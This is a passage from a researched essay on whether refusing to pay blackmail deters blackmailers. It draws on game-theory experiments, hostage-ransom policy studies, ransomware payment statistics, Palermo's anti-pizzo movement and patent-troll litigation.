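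Some evolutionary models explain rejection without any detection. Rejecting an offer of almost nothing costs so little that natural selection acts only weakly against it, and proposers adapt by offering more. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2023), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, rebuilt three leading models and found that in two of them the original results came from a bias in how mutations arose. The explanation also doesn't fit blackmail well, because refusing Alice costs Bob $9,000 more than paying her.

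In one respect, pride works better against blackmail than in bargaining. Proposers who can choose their partners prefer responders who seldom reject offers, so a tough bargainer may lose business, whereas Bob would be glad if Alice left him alone.

Unfortunately, the emotions that can make a victim's threat to retaliate more believable can also strengthen Alice's original threat. Akdeniz and van Veelen give the example of mafia bosses who collect more protection money because they are committed to destroying businesses that don't pay enough. Medical Xpress' *Angry faces back up verbal threats, making them seem more credible* (2014) describes research in which a negotiator threatened to walk away unless the other side met his demands. An angry expression made the threat more credible and led to higher offers, and the article notes that faces are harder to control than words. The experiment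 in *Credible Threats* tested the defensive use of anger. When players could send messages, their threats changed what others expected, led to more costly punishment, and deterred others from exploiting them.

### Why people reject unfair offers

The ultimatum game is the best-known evidence that people will give up money rather than accept bad treatment. Responders often reject offers of less than 40% of the total from human proposers, according to *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability*, but they reject far fewer if they think the proposer is a computer. *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game* suggests one reason. A proposer makes a low offer only if he thinks the responder will probably accept it, so the responder may take the offer as an insult. Alice's letter is insulting in the same way, since she probably wouldn't have written it if she thought Bob would refuse.

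An angry responder might reject an unfair offer regardless of the result, or because she wants the proposer to lose. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment designed to separate these explanations. In ten sessions with 14 to 18 people each, proposers offered either an even split or one that gave themselves 80%. Each person played 48 rounds with changing partners. In half the rounds, a rejection left both players with nothing. In the other half, called the impunity game, the proposer kept his share even if the responder rejected hers. Only the responders knew which game they were playing, so unfair offers were about equally common in both.

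Responders rejected 33.3% of unfair offers in the ordinary game but only 6.5% in the impunity game, even though they reported more anger at unfair offers in the impunity game. Buskens and colleagues also measured activity in the frowning muscles and found that it did not predict rejection. They conclude that responders reject unfair offers because they want to reduce inequality or retaliate against the proposer, and that anger doesn't override this aim. *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes* also reports more rejections of unequal offers when a rejection hurt the proposer. However, other researchers have found similar rejection rates in the two games.

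These results fit Schwarz's proposal fairly well, since it requires Bob to want Alice not to profit, whether or not he is in a rage. The results fit less well with the idea that anger commits people by making them ignore consequences.

The ultimatum game provides much less evidence about whether people would refuse a blackmailer when refusing is very expensive. A responder who rejects a fifth of the total gives up 25 cents for every dollar she denies the proposer, whereas Bob gives up $6 for every dollar he denies Alice, or 24 times as much. Accepting an unfair offer also leaves the responder better off than if the proposer had never appeared, while blackmail leaves the victim worse off. This could make Bob angrier than any responder in a laboratory, but we can't tell from the experiments whether he would be willing to pay 24 times as much for revenge.

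### Playing against an extortioner

Experiments with repeated games come closer to extortion. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies for the repeated game that let one player fix how the two players' scores are related. An extortioner using such a strategy always defects after the other player defects, and cooperates slightly more than half the time after the other player cooperates. The other player then earns the most by always cooperating, but the extortioner gains even more from this.

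In *Extortion* (2021), the biologist Milinski describes the first test of this strategy on people, which he ran with Christian Hilbe and Torsten Röhl in 2014. Participants played 60 rounds against an extortionate program without knowing it was a program, and it outscored every one of them. They gave in more and more during the first half, but then held back before their cooperation reached 75%. This lowered their own earnings a little and the program's much more. *Zero-determinant strategies in iterated multi-strategy games* (2014) adds that although extortion beat each human opponent, it earned less than a generous strategy did.

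Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2015) later got the opposite result in *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*. They paired people with computer players for many rounds, and the extortionate strategy earned more than the generous one. So human resentment doesn't always make extortion unprofitable.

A program also can't learn from resistance, but a human extortioner might. Milinski describes an experiment in which students played one another and some could earn a bonus by outscoring their partner. Without a bonus, generous strategies prevailed. Players who could earn the bonus often turned to extortion, and resistance didn't make them more cooperative; in all but one group, they became less cooperative.

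In a further experiment, one player acted as an employer who played separately with two workers. When employers could not replace their workers, only one employer met the researchers' definition of an extortioner. When employers could swap a worker for an idle player every ten rounds, almost half met the definition, and they earned more than the other employers. Workers who resisted risked being replaced. A blackmail victim doesn't have this reason to give in, because he would be glad to be replaced.

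In *Outlearning extortioners* (2023), Xingru Chen and Feng Fu argue that "unbending" strategies, which do well against extortioners without giving in, can foster fairness and cooperation. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) examines win-stay lose-shift, a simple strategy that repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Suppose an extortioner takes χ times as large a share of the gains from cooperation as the other player. In a population of extortioners and win-stay lose-shift players, the win-stay lose-shift players earn more if the population has more than 1 + χ players in total. If χ is 3, five players are enough.

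Part of the reason is that extortioners do badly against each other, because they end up always defecting. This is little help against blackmail, since blackmailers seldom deal with other blackmailers. The extortioners in these games also have no equivalent of Alice's letters. They take most of the benefit from working together, so a player who resists them gives up only a small share. The experiments show that people often give in at first and then resist when they lose little by resisting, but not that anyone would accept a loss ten times the demand.

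### Bystanders who punish

If other people punish blackmailers out of anger, a victim doesn't have to do all the punishing himself. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit*, studied why people punish someone who has treated a stranger badly. In their first study, one person divided $10 with a recipient who had no say. A third person had $5 and could reduce what the divider kept by 20% for each dollar spent. When asked what they would do if the divider kept everything, 55% of 119 people chose to spend at least $1, and 15% chose to spend all $5. They had to commit before learning whether their decision would count.

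Bob's button offers the same rate, destroying $2 for every $1 he spends. If 55% of Alice's victims paid her and then pressed such a button, and the rest just paid, she would lose an average of $100 per letter. That could deter her even if she couldn't tell which victims were vengeful. But in the second study, which Krasnow and colleagues ran online with smaller sums, people punished only about 35% of unfair divisions. At that rate, Alice would gain an average of $300 per letter. Both rates are only a rough guide to what Bob would do with $1,000 of his own, because the punishers in these studies were spending a few dollars or cents that the experimenters had given them.

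Krasnow and colleagues think people punish on a stranger's behalf because they suspect that the offender may mistreat them too. In the first study, dividers who gave less to the recipient also cared less about the punisher's earnings, and punishers guessed this correctly. In one condition of the second study, punishers learned how the divider had treated both them and another person. Their own treatment affected how much they punished seven times as much as the other person's treatment, whose effect was not statistically significant. In *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues (2012) had also found that people's behaviour fitted personal gain better than the upkeep of group norms.

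So Bob's neighbours are more likely to help punish Alice if they think she may blackmail them too. If she convinces them that she wants only Bob's money, their anger may fade.

Many people don't punish at all. *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment* reports that never punishing was the most common strategy in a set of anonymous, one-off games. Of those who never punished, 72% said they would have reduced someone's bonus if it had been free but didn't want to pay to do it. The paper suggests that fear of retaliation may also hold people back, as it might if Alice still had copies of the letters.

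### When anger misfires

Krasnow and colleagues explain punishment between strangers by the conditions in which human minds evolved. People lived in groups of tens, or more rarely hundreds, and someone who mistreated others was likely to turn up again. Anger that protected people in such groups may persist in anonymous encounters where it does no good. If a criminal abroad sends the same threat to a million addresses, one recipient's fury can't have deterred him, and perhaps nobody else will hear of it. But the fury could still lead the recipient to refuse a small payment and lose his career as a result.

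Akdeniz and van Veelen give a different account of where such feelings came from. They point out that people can tell quite accurately whether a game is likely to continue, and argue that some departures from selfishness evolved for single encounters, where a visible commitment can also be an advantage. Their argument is a reason not to dismiss anger in one-off dealings as a mistake, but it applies only when the other person can see the commitment, and an anonymous criminal can't.

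Someone who relies on pride can reply that a more selective feeling wouldn't deter anybody. If Bob's pride disappeared whenever refusing would cost him more than $5,000, Alice would only need to threaten something worse. If it disappeared whenever nobody was watching, she would write to him in private. Pride that rarely failed might still deter her, but pride that failed in conditions she could arrange would be useless.

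This reply works against Alice, who knows Bob, but not against the anonymous criminal. The criminal couldn't have taken Bob's pride into account, so Bob would lose no protection by setting it aside and paying. The ideal feeling would therefore depend on whether the blackmailer could have known what Bob is like, not on how much refusing would harm him.

Human feelings adjust in some of these ways. People reject fewer offers when the proposer is a computer or when rejection can't hurt the proposer. *Punishment* describes a game in which people punished more when future partners would hear about it. But Buskens and colleagues found that responders in the ordinary game rejected a third of unfair offers, even though proposers learned only their total score at the end and so couldn't tell who had rejected what.

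Such mistakes are serious in blackmail. As with a resolution to refuse, Bob's pride must deter more than nine $1,000 demands to make up for each promotion he loses by mistakenly refusing. Paying and then taking revenge with his button would be a much less serious mistake, but he can't take revenge on a blackmailer he can't identify.

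## Whether blackmailers respond to refusal

Being known or predicted to refuse helps a victim only if blackmailers threaten refusers less often than payers. The reputation models, FDT and the case for pride each give a reason to expect this, but how much less often is an empirical question. If D/L is 0.1 and blackmailers always carry out their threats, Bob would have to receive fewer than a tenth as many letters as a man who pays for refusing to leave him better off.

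Private blackmail leaves little evidence, because victims who pay keep quiet and so do many who refuse. Kidnappings, ransomware attacks, protection rackets and patent suits leave more of a public record, but comparing payers with refusers can still mislead. Some people who claim to have refused paid in secret. Blackmailers also choose victims for reasons unrelated to willingness to pay, such as how easy they are to reach. And if blackmailers can't tell who will refuse until after they have made the threat, refusers will receive as many threats as anyone else, even if their refusals make threats less profitable overall.

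### Pledges never to pay for hostages

The American policy of making no concessions to terrorists who hold hostages dates from March 1973, when the group Black September seized two American diplomats in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon told reporters that the United States would not give in to "blackmail demands". The gunmen heard the news and killed both diplomats and a Belgian official a few hours later. Defenders of the policy usually argue that nobody will kidnap Americans if there is nothing to gain by it.

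Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used a simple game to ask when a government would want to bind itself in this way. The government first chooses how much to spend on protection, which affects how likely an attempt to seize hostages is to fail. The terrorists then attack if they expect to gain. Suppose an attempt fails with probability f, at a cost of c to the terrorists. If it succeeds, they gain m when the government concedes, which they expect with probability q, and n when it refuses. They attack if

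(1 − f) × (qm + (1 − q)n) > f × c.

If the group fully believes the government's pledge, q is zero, but it still attacks if (1 − f) × n is greater than f × c. The pledge therefore can't deter a group that values the publicity enough. If the group values publicity as much as it values avoiding a failed attempt, it will attack whenever it has a better than even chance of seizing somebody.

Sandler and Arce explain in *Terrorism & game theory* (2003) that the pledge works only under four conditions. The terrorists must believe it, and they must gain nothing except through concessions. The government must know beforehand what it would lose by refusing, and it must spend enough on protection to make attempts fail. Sandler and Arce consider each condition doubtful in practice. The government makes the pledge before it knows who the hostages will be, so it does not know L, the loss from refusing.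 A government that would refuse to pay for one traveller may concede for a group of schoolchildren. Israel was prepared to trade prisoners for the schoolchildren whom terrorists held at Maalot in 1974. The Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to free Americans in Lebanon, and the kidnappers there took more hostages while the sales went on.

Brian Jenkins (2018) reviews the evidence for the American no-concessions policy in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* and argues that kidnappers may not know about the policy, may not believe it, or may not care. A University of Maryland database lists 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016. Unknown perpetrators carried out 118 of them, and most of these look like the work of criminal gangs seeking money. The policy gives such gangs no reason to stop, because it binds only the government and families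 and employers can still pay. Other kidnappers make their demands of the local government, or want an excuse to kill the hostage and blame Washington.

### Whether countries that refuse lose fewer people

The strongest evidence for deterrence comes from a 2016 study by Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler, which Jenkins describes. They compared kidnappings of citizens from three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries whose governments reportedly pay. The table shows how often somebody made concessions to free the hostages.

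| Nationality of hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, kidnappers won concessions slightly more often for Americans than for citizens of the countries that reportedly pay, despite the American pledge to make none. Kidnappers who judged the United States by its record rather than its pledge therefore had no reason to avoid Americans. After 2001, concessions were clearly less common for Americans, though even for citizens of the paying countries about three cases in four ended without one.

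Brandt and his colleagues then fitted a statistical model that estimates the underlying rate of kidnappings and when it changed. They found that winning concessions led terrorists to carry out 64% to 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more over the longer period from 1978. They concluded that the United States and Britain had avoided an 87% rise in the median rate at which terrorists kidnapped their citizens, although both countries' citizens would still be targets for publicity and revenge.

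Other statistical studies have similar findings. Brandt and Sandler (2009), in *Hostage taking*, compared how past concessions, violent endings and deaths affected later hostage-taking, and found that concessions had the strongest effect on later kidnappings. Reich, an economist at Massey University, studied 1,448 events in 125 countries from 1978 to 2005 and found that, in annual data, a 10% higher rate of negotiation was associated with about 7% more terrorist activity. However, monthly data for individual countries gave no clear result, and agreeing to negotiate does not necessarily mean paying.

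Studies that count hostages by nationality have found no sign of deterrence. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) covers 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken since 2001, including 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 British citizens. It found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. A 2015 West Point study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, which Jenkins also reviews, reached a similar conclusion about jihadist groups. They thought most kidnappers took whoever was available.

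Raw counts like these are weak evidence for or against deterrence. The United States and Britain both refuse to pay, but only the United States lost far fewer hostages than France relative to its population. It has about five times as many people as France and lost 1.6 times as many hostages, while Britain has about the same population as France and lost almost as many. A proper comparison would need to account for how many of each country's citizens were living or travelling in places like Iraq and northern Mali. Jenkins points out that al-Qaeda's kidnappers in former French North Africa found Europeans easier to catch than Americans, so French losses there may have had little to do with French ransoms.

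Both sides could also be right. If a ransom encourages a group to kidnap more people, but the group grabs whatever foreigner it can find, paying will increase kidnappings without making the payer's own citizens special targets. Loertscher and Milton allow for this possibility. The refusing country would then suffer all the harm from its refusals but share the benefit with every other country, like a lone victim who punishes a blackmailer. But Brandt and his colleagues found differences between groups of countries, so this can't fully reconcile the results.

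The harm that refusal does to hostages is easier to see. According to New America, 81% of non-British EU hostages held by jihadist groups regained their freedom, compared with 33% of the British and 25% of the Americans. France tried to take a harder line from 2010, and 12 of the 16 French deaths in New America's database came after that. Jenkins points out that the American figure probably partly reflects how much these groups hate the United States, and notes that non-jihadist captors murdered 6% of their British hostages, compared with 32% for jihadists.

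Even on the most favourable estimate of deterrence, a country that refuses to pay ransoms may lose more citizens than one that pays. Suppose jihadists would take 187 of a country's citizens if it paid and 100 if it refused, the 87% difference that Brandt and his colleagues found. If 81% of the hostages came home when it paid and 33% when it refused, it would lose 36 people by paying and 67 by refusing. It would lose fewer by refusing only if at least 65% of its hostages came home anyway.

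This calculation leaves out what kidnappers can buy with the ransom. Jenkins suggests thinking of a ransom in terms of how many assault rifles it would buy, so the true D may be much larger than the sum demanded. D varies a good deal, though. Kidnapping became a main source of money for al-Qaeda's affiliates in North Africa and Yemen, whereas ransoms provided at most 4% of ISIS's income in 2014, according to New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die*.

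### Kidnappers who change their targets

Individual campaigns give clearer evidence that kidnappers respond to what they can get. In September 1969, Brazil released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador. In June 1970, it released 40 for the German ambassador, and after a kidnapping that December, it released 70 for the Swiss ambassador. Jenkins thinks this pattern suggests that Brazil's willingness to release prisoners invited further attempts and larger demands.

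In 1970, Uruguay refused to release 150 prisoners in exchange for an American adviser held by the Tupamaro guerrillas, and the guerrillas killed him. They kidnapped the British ambassador in January 1971. Many of their kidnappings were for publicity and came with no demand, so a pledge to make no concessions could not have deterred them.

In Argentina, refusal changed who the victims were. The government refused to give in, so the guerrillas turned to companies, which paid. Ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. When foreign companies withdrew their expatriate managers, the guerrillas kidnapped local employees instead. Refusal by one group thus gave that group some protection but made things worse for the next. Sandler and Arce report a similar effect elsewhere from airport security. The introduction of metal detectors in January 1973, they write, led terrorists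 to switch at once from hijacking planes to kidnapping people.

By the mid-1970s, kidnappings had declined in all three South American countries, although one government had made concessions and two had not. Jenkins attributes the decline mainly to the destruction of the guerrilla groups, often by brutal means, and thinks that what happens to the kidnappers is generally the most important factor. In the United States, families routinely pay ransoms to ordinary criminals, often with the FBI's help, but kidnapping for ransom has stayed uncommon because the kidnappers usually go to prison. This is better evidence for the punishment rule, as carried out by the police, than for the refusal rule.

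Italy tried to force families to refuse with a 1991 law under which magistrates freeze the assets of a kidnap victim's close relatives so that they cannot raise a ransom. Kidnappings for ransom became rare in the following years, but they had peaked in the late 1970s, and many of the Calabrian gangs behind them were moving into the drug trade. Jenkins says that bans in Italy and Colombia had little apparent effect. He also warns that a ban can drive negotiations underground, in which case official records will undercount ransoms and possibly kidnappings. If the Italian state did pay for its two hostages in Iraq, it did not follow the rule it imposed on families.

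### How many victims of ransomware pay

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until he pays for the key. Gangs that use it now also steal data nearly every time and threaten to publish it, which makes the crime much more like Alice's. Most figures on ransomware come from firms that sell security services or help companies after an attack, and each firm counts different victims.

Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, reports the largest drop in the share of ransomware victims who pay. It estimates that 78.9% paid in 2022, 72.2% in 2023, about 63% in 2024 and about 28% in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. Coveware, which handles negotiations and recovery for its clients, reported a rate of 23% for the third quarter of 2025, according to TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?*. A Coveware specialist gave a rate of 19% for the second quarter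 of 2026 in ASCII.jp's *「身代金を払えば復元できる」は過去の幻想* (2026).

The consultancies S-RM and FGS Global found the opposite trend in their data on incidents from 2025, where the share of ransomware victims who paid rose from 14% to 24%, according to IDM's *Ransom Payments Surge as Ransomware Groups Multiply*. Ransomnews, which collects public reports, found the lowest rate. DCOD's *Ransomware : moins de 10 % des victimes paient la rançon* (2026) reports that slightly under 9% of victims whose decision became public in the first eight months of 2026 had paid.

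| Firm | Victims it counts | Latest share who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | Estimate from cryptocurrency payments, 2025 | 28% |
| S-RM and FGS Global | Incidents they worked on, 2025 | 24% |
| Coveware | Its own clients, second quarter of 2026 | 19% |
| Ransomnews | Victims whose decision became public, January to August 2026 | Just under 9% |

The Ransomnews figure for the share of victims who pay is probably too low, because companies that pay have much more reason to hide their decision than companies that refuse. Of more than 9,500 incidents since 2018, only 1,748 have a known outcome, and 244 of those victims paid. If victims in the cases with unknown outcomes paid much more often, the true rate would be several times higher.

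The drop in Chainalysis's figures is also hard to reconcile with its other estimates. According to TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge*, the firm found that attacks rose by 50% in 2025 while the number of payments stayed roughly flat. Those changes would have cut the share of victims who paid from 63% to about 42%, not to the 28% Chainalysis reported. The counts behind the figures probably differ, so they don't reliably show that the refusal rate suddenly doubled. The four sources do agree that most victims now refuse.

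Refusal has had much less effect on the gangs' income. Chainalysis estimates that victims paid $820 million in 2025, only 8% less than the year before (LeMagIT, *Rançongiciel : comment les défenses progressent malgré la hausse des attaques*, 2026). The median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,556. In Coveware's data for the second quarter of 2026, the average payment nearly tripled to $1.88 million while the median halved to $150,000. A few law firms had paid the Silent Ransom gang very large sums to keep their clients' records private. The average fell to just over $1 million in the third quarter.

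### Why victims refuse

Most of these refusals seem to come from act-by-act reasoning. A company with good backups can restore its files without the key, which lowers L. S-RM and FGS Global found that 69% of victims had mostly usable backups. Still, 30% of those with fully usable backups paid, presumably to stop the gang from publishing the stolen data.

Victims have also learned that blackmailers may not stay silent after being paid. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) attributes the record low partly to this, and gives a payment rate of only 15% where the attackers stole data without locking any files. Coveware's specialist told ASCII.jp of one victim who had paid eight times. Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026) reports that MIP Holdings, a South African technology company, paid a gang called The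 Gentlemen to delete its data, and that the gang later began listing the company's clients on its own website to extract ransoms from them too.

The size of the demand matters as well. In the Ransomnews data, the median demand was $700,000 when victims refused and $250,000 when they paid. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) observes that the Akira gang attacks many mid-sized companies, generally asks them for less, and is paid more often than average. Both patterns are what we would expect if victims compare D with L. But the companies that receive large demands are usually larger and may have better backups, so the difference is not all due to price.

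A gang learns little from a refusal of this kind about how the victim would act in a different case. A company that refuses because its backups worked may pay next time if they fail. A refuser therefore has more trouble earning the sort of reputation described in the models, and even a gang that keeps careful records may reasonably try again.

### Whether fewer payments have meant fewer attacks

Blackmailers have not responded to refusal so far. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) reports that Check Point, a security company, counted 2,830 victims on the gangs' websites in the third quarter of 2026, the most on record. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026) gives similar totals from two other firms for the same quarter. Comparitech counted 2,627, up 61% on a year earlier, and Nord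 Security counted 2,894, up 50%.

These totals come largely from criminals' own claims. Only 247 of the 2,627 victims Comparitech counted had confirmed an attack. One gang, DeadLock, posted most of its victims in a single batch in July, and these appear to be older cases.

A subtler problem is that gangs use these websites mainly to pressure victims who have not paid, so more refusals lead to more listings even if the number of attacks stays the same. If a gang attacks 100 companies and lists only those that refuse, it lists 37 when 63 pay and 72 when 28 pay. At Chainalysis's payment rates, listings would therefore have almost doubled in 2025 with no extra attacks. The reported increase was only 50%, so one could argue that attacks fell.

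That argument doesn't work for the following year. Coveware's payment rate was 23% in the third quarter of 2025 and a little under 25% a year later, so the share of victims who refused hardly changed, but the listings grew by at least 50%. Unless the gangs had begun to invent many more victims, attacks increased.

Attacking can still be worthwhile when most victims refuse, and it seems to be getting easier. If total payments fell by 8% while attacks rose by 50%, the average attack brought in about 39% less in 2025 than in 2024. But stealing data takes less work than locking files, and Nord Security's researchers think this is a large part of why attacks keep rising. Infosecurity Magazine also suggests that AI has let gangs attack faster and on a larger scale. There may still be fewer attacks than if everyone had paid, but nobody can observe how many there would have been.

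Gangs that attack in bulk often can't avoid refusers either. Akira accounted for nearly 70% of the incidents involving SonicWall remote-access devices in S-RM's data. A gang that breaks in wherever it finds a faulty device learns who owns the device only afterwards, when most of the work is done and sending a ransom note takes almost no extra effort. Silent Ransom is more selective, but it seems to choose law firms because their secrets are so damaging, which means a high L. It may care little about a victim's policy on ransoms.

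Gangs also do not reliably drop the matter when a victim refuses, although backward induction predicts that they would. The Swiss train manufacturer Stadler Rail rejected a demand for 10 million francs in July 2026, and the Everest gang published 201 gigabytes of its data. The state of Berlin refused to pay 30 bitcoin, worth about $2.3 million, and the Rhysida gang released more than 5 terabytes of data, including personal information about citizens. Publishing brought the gangs nothing from these two victims, but their other victims could see what happened after a refusal.

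Police action has had mixed results. LockBit, once among the largest gangs, dropped out of the top ten in 2026, two years after a police operation disrupted it. Researchers believe the hackers who worked with it moved to its rivals and saw no reason to return. Nord Security credits police takedowns with reducing attacks in 2025, but Chainalysis counted a 50% increase in attacks that year.

### Laws against paying

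A law against paying should be more convincing than a company's own promise, because officials who might otherwise give in would have to break the law to pay. A 2021 budget law in North Carolina forbids state agencies and local governments to pay ransomware gangs or even communicate with them. Florida similarly banned payments by state agencies, counties and cities in 2022. The North Carolina law describes attackers who encrypt data and then offer to decrypt it, so it fits less well now that many gangs only steal data without encrypting it.

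The British government announced in July 2025 that it intended to extend its ban on ransom payments by central government departments to the whole public sector and operators of critical infrastructure. Private companies would have to notify the authorities before paying. In September 2026, DCOD described legal bans on payments by public bodies in both North Carolina and the United Kingdom, but still called the wider British measure a proposal. Australia takes a milder approach, requiring companies to report the ransoms they pay, which should at least give researchers better figures.

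It is hard to tell whether the two American bans have deterred attackers. A fair test would compare attacks on public bodies in North Carolina and Florida with attacks on similar bodies in neighbouring states, before and after the laws. But public bodies might have reported attacks more or less readily once paying became illegal, and few towns suffer enough attacks for a change to stand out. Comparitech found that attacks on governments worldwide rose by 36% in the third quarter of 2026, but this figure can't be used to judge the bans because most of those governments are not under one.

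A ban could also fail because attackers don't know the law or don't check. It would work best against a gang that deliberately targeted public bodies and knew that Florida's law differed from Georgia's. Even then, the gang might turn to private companies, as the Argentine guerrillas did.

### Refusing together

Laboratory evidence suggests another way extortionists adapt. In *Coping with Digital Extortion*, Chen, Wang and Lan had one participant play an attacker and two play companies with valuable data. The companies first decided whether to buy protection. The attacker saw their decisions, chose whether to attack one of them, and set a ransom. If the attack succeeded, the victim could either pay the ransom or refuse, in which case the victim lost the data and the attacker got nothing. A purely selfish victim would pay any ransom up to the value of the data.

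The researchers then tried to persuade the companies to refuse, either by telling them that they ought to or by telling them what others did. In separate versions, they fined companies that paid, or let all the companies chat with each other. In their analysis, the appeals made paying less attractive, but none of these measures significantly reduced the share of victims who paid, partly because the attackers lowered their ransoms. In their model, a greater dislike of paying mainly reduces the ransom, while a greater willingness to buy protection does more to reduce the number of attacks.

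Lower ransoms benefit victims, but they also reduce D/L, so a group that has agreed never to pay would be more tempted to give in with each discount.

The best-known attempt at collective refusal is in Palermo, where the Sicilian Mafia has long demanded protection money, the *pizzo*, from businesses. Refusing alone was dangerous. In January 1991, the clothing manufacturer Libero Grassi announced in a newspaper that he would not pay. Other business owners gave him little support, and the Mafia killed him that August.

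In June 2004 a group of young people covered Palermo with stickers saying that a people who pay the *pizzo*, the Mafia's protection money, are a people without dignity. Their movement, Addiopizzo ("goodbye, *pizzo*"), later published a list of businesses that refused to pay and asked customers to shop there. The list began in 2006 with about a hundred businesses and has grown to around a thousand. Addiopizzo also helps traders who go to the police and supports them in court.

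This changes several things for a trader who receives a demand. Customers make up some of what he might lose by refusing. The Mafia can't single him out as easily as it did Grassi, and hurting him would attract the police and the newspapers. His refusal is also public before anyone threatens him, so an extortionist doesn't have to guess whether he will refuse. Former mafiosi have reportedly told prosecutors that they left members alone because approaching them was more trouble than it was worth. If so, this is a rare case of blackmailers saying that they avoid refusers.

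Still, the list can't be credited with the whole difference between members and other traders. Traders choose whether to join, and those who do may be the ones the Mafia was least likely to threaten anyway, such as newcomers or owners in safer districts. The police also arrested many Palermo bosses in the same years. And if the collectors simply went next door, some of the extortion that members avoided fell on their neighbours. Shopkeepers who pay rarely admit it, so nobody can count them reliably.

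### Patent claimants who can see who will fight

A patent claimant can learn much more about a target in advance. Some companies, which critics call patent trolls, make no products but buy patents and sue businesses for infringing them. Even a weak suit can be expensive to fight, so a business may settle for less than its lawyers would charge. The settlement is then D and the cost of a defence is L, although a claimant with a good case is simply enforcing its rights.

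In *Patent Trolls* (2019), Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Scott Duke Kominers found, using a large set of American patent cases, that these claimants sue firms with plenty of cash, including cash from parts of the business unrelated to the disputed patent. How closely a firm's own patents resembled the claimant's made little difference. The claimants also tended to choose firms that were busy with unrelated lawsuits or seemed likely to settle for other reasons. Companies that make products did not target cash in the same way when they sued each other.

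These claimants do seem to consider who will fight. They can read a company's accounts and court records before they sue, and a suit costs them enough to make the research worthwhile, whereas a ransomware gang that has already broken in can send a ransom note to every victim. But the link with cash also shows that refusal offers limited protection. A rich firm that fights most of its cases may still be a better target than a poor one that always settles, because the rich firm's occasional settlements are so much larger.

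## Blackmailers who commit first or cannot be influenced

Refusing protects Bob from Alice only if her decision to threaten him depends on what she expects him to do. A patent claimant, for example, can look up which firms fight before deciding whom to sue. Other blackmailers never check, or they check and make the threat anyway, and they may have deliberately arranged for their decision not to depend on the victim's response.

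### Blackmailers who threaten everyone or misjudge their victims

The simplest case is a criminal who sends the same threat to every address on a list, as some ransomware gangs do, and always carries it out against people who refuse. Under both FDT and CDT, Bob should then pay whenever D is less than L, because his willingness to pay has no effect on whether he is threatened.

The criminal ignores Bob, but unlike a boulder, he will stop if the list as a whole becomes unprofitable. If he stands to gain and lose the same sums as Alice, he makes money as long as fewer than two thirds of the people on the list refuse. Bob can't change that alone, but under FDT he chooses as if for everyone who reasons as he does. If half the list already refuses, Bob and those who reason like him can end the campaign by refusing only if they make up at least another sixth of it. If they make up only a tenth,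 the threats continue and each of them loses $9,000 more than if they had paid.

Another blackmailer might be willing to leave refusers alone but mistake Bob for a payer. If such mistakes are random, the condition that the error rate must be below D/L covers them. But some blackmailers make the same mistake about everybody. A blackmailer who would pay in Bob's place may assume that anyone would, and may lash out when someone refuses.

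Suppose 5% of Bob's potential blackmailers are careless in this way and always post the letters when he refuses, while the other 95% are careful and never threaten a refuser. Refusing everyone costs Bob an average of $500 per potential blackmailer, and paying everyone costs him $1,000. But if he is a known refuser, any threat he gets must come from a careless blackmailer, whom his policy could not have deterred. It seems he should pay the careless ones and refuse the rest, which would cost him $50 on average.

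But careful blackmailers would then gain by seeming careless. They might write wild letters or send a hired man who has no authority to discuss terms. If more than about 47% of them could pass as careless, Bob would do better to refuse everyone. When a hired man delivers the threat, Bob can at least base his decision on the person who sent him, who does care whether the threat is profitable.

### Making an example of refusers

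A blackmailer with many victims, like the extortionist with twenty targets, may even welcome a refuser to make an example of. Some people see American plea bargaining this way. A prosecutor threatens each defendant with a long list of charges, and most plead guilty to something lesser. When a defendant refuses, the prosecutor must occasionally go to trial on every charge to keep the threat believable. Whether or not this is blackmail, a defendant who announces that he will never plead guilty may just be offering himself as the example.

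A policy of never paying may not protect a victim even if the blackmailer believes he will stick to it. Suppose Alice has letters about Bob and 19 other people, who all know that Bob never pays. If she leaves him alone, the others may conclude that refusing works. Posting his letters would cost her $500, but if sparing him led even one of the others to refuse, she would lose a $1,000 payment. So she may threaten Bob and post his letters even though she knows he won't pay. He is safe only if the others believe she spared him because of something they lack and can't imitate.

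Refusal works much better if everyone joins in. If all 20 refuse, Alice receives nothing, and posting all the letters would cost her $10,000. Likewise, the courts could not hear all the cases if every defendant insisted on a trial, but each defendant has a strong reason to settle while the others refuse.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* considers a threat against ten people at once. Each would like the others to pay, since the threatener might then drop the matter. Paying is also risky, because the threatener may carry out the threat anyway if the others refuse. The essay tentatively suggests that a group could therefore be harder to extort than a single victim.

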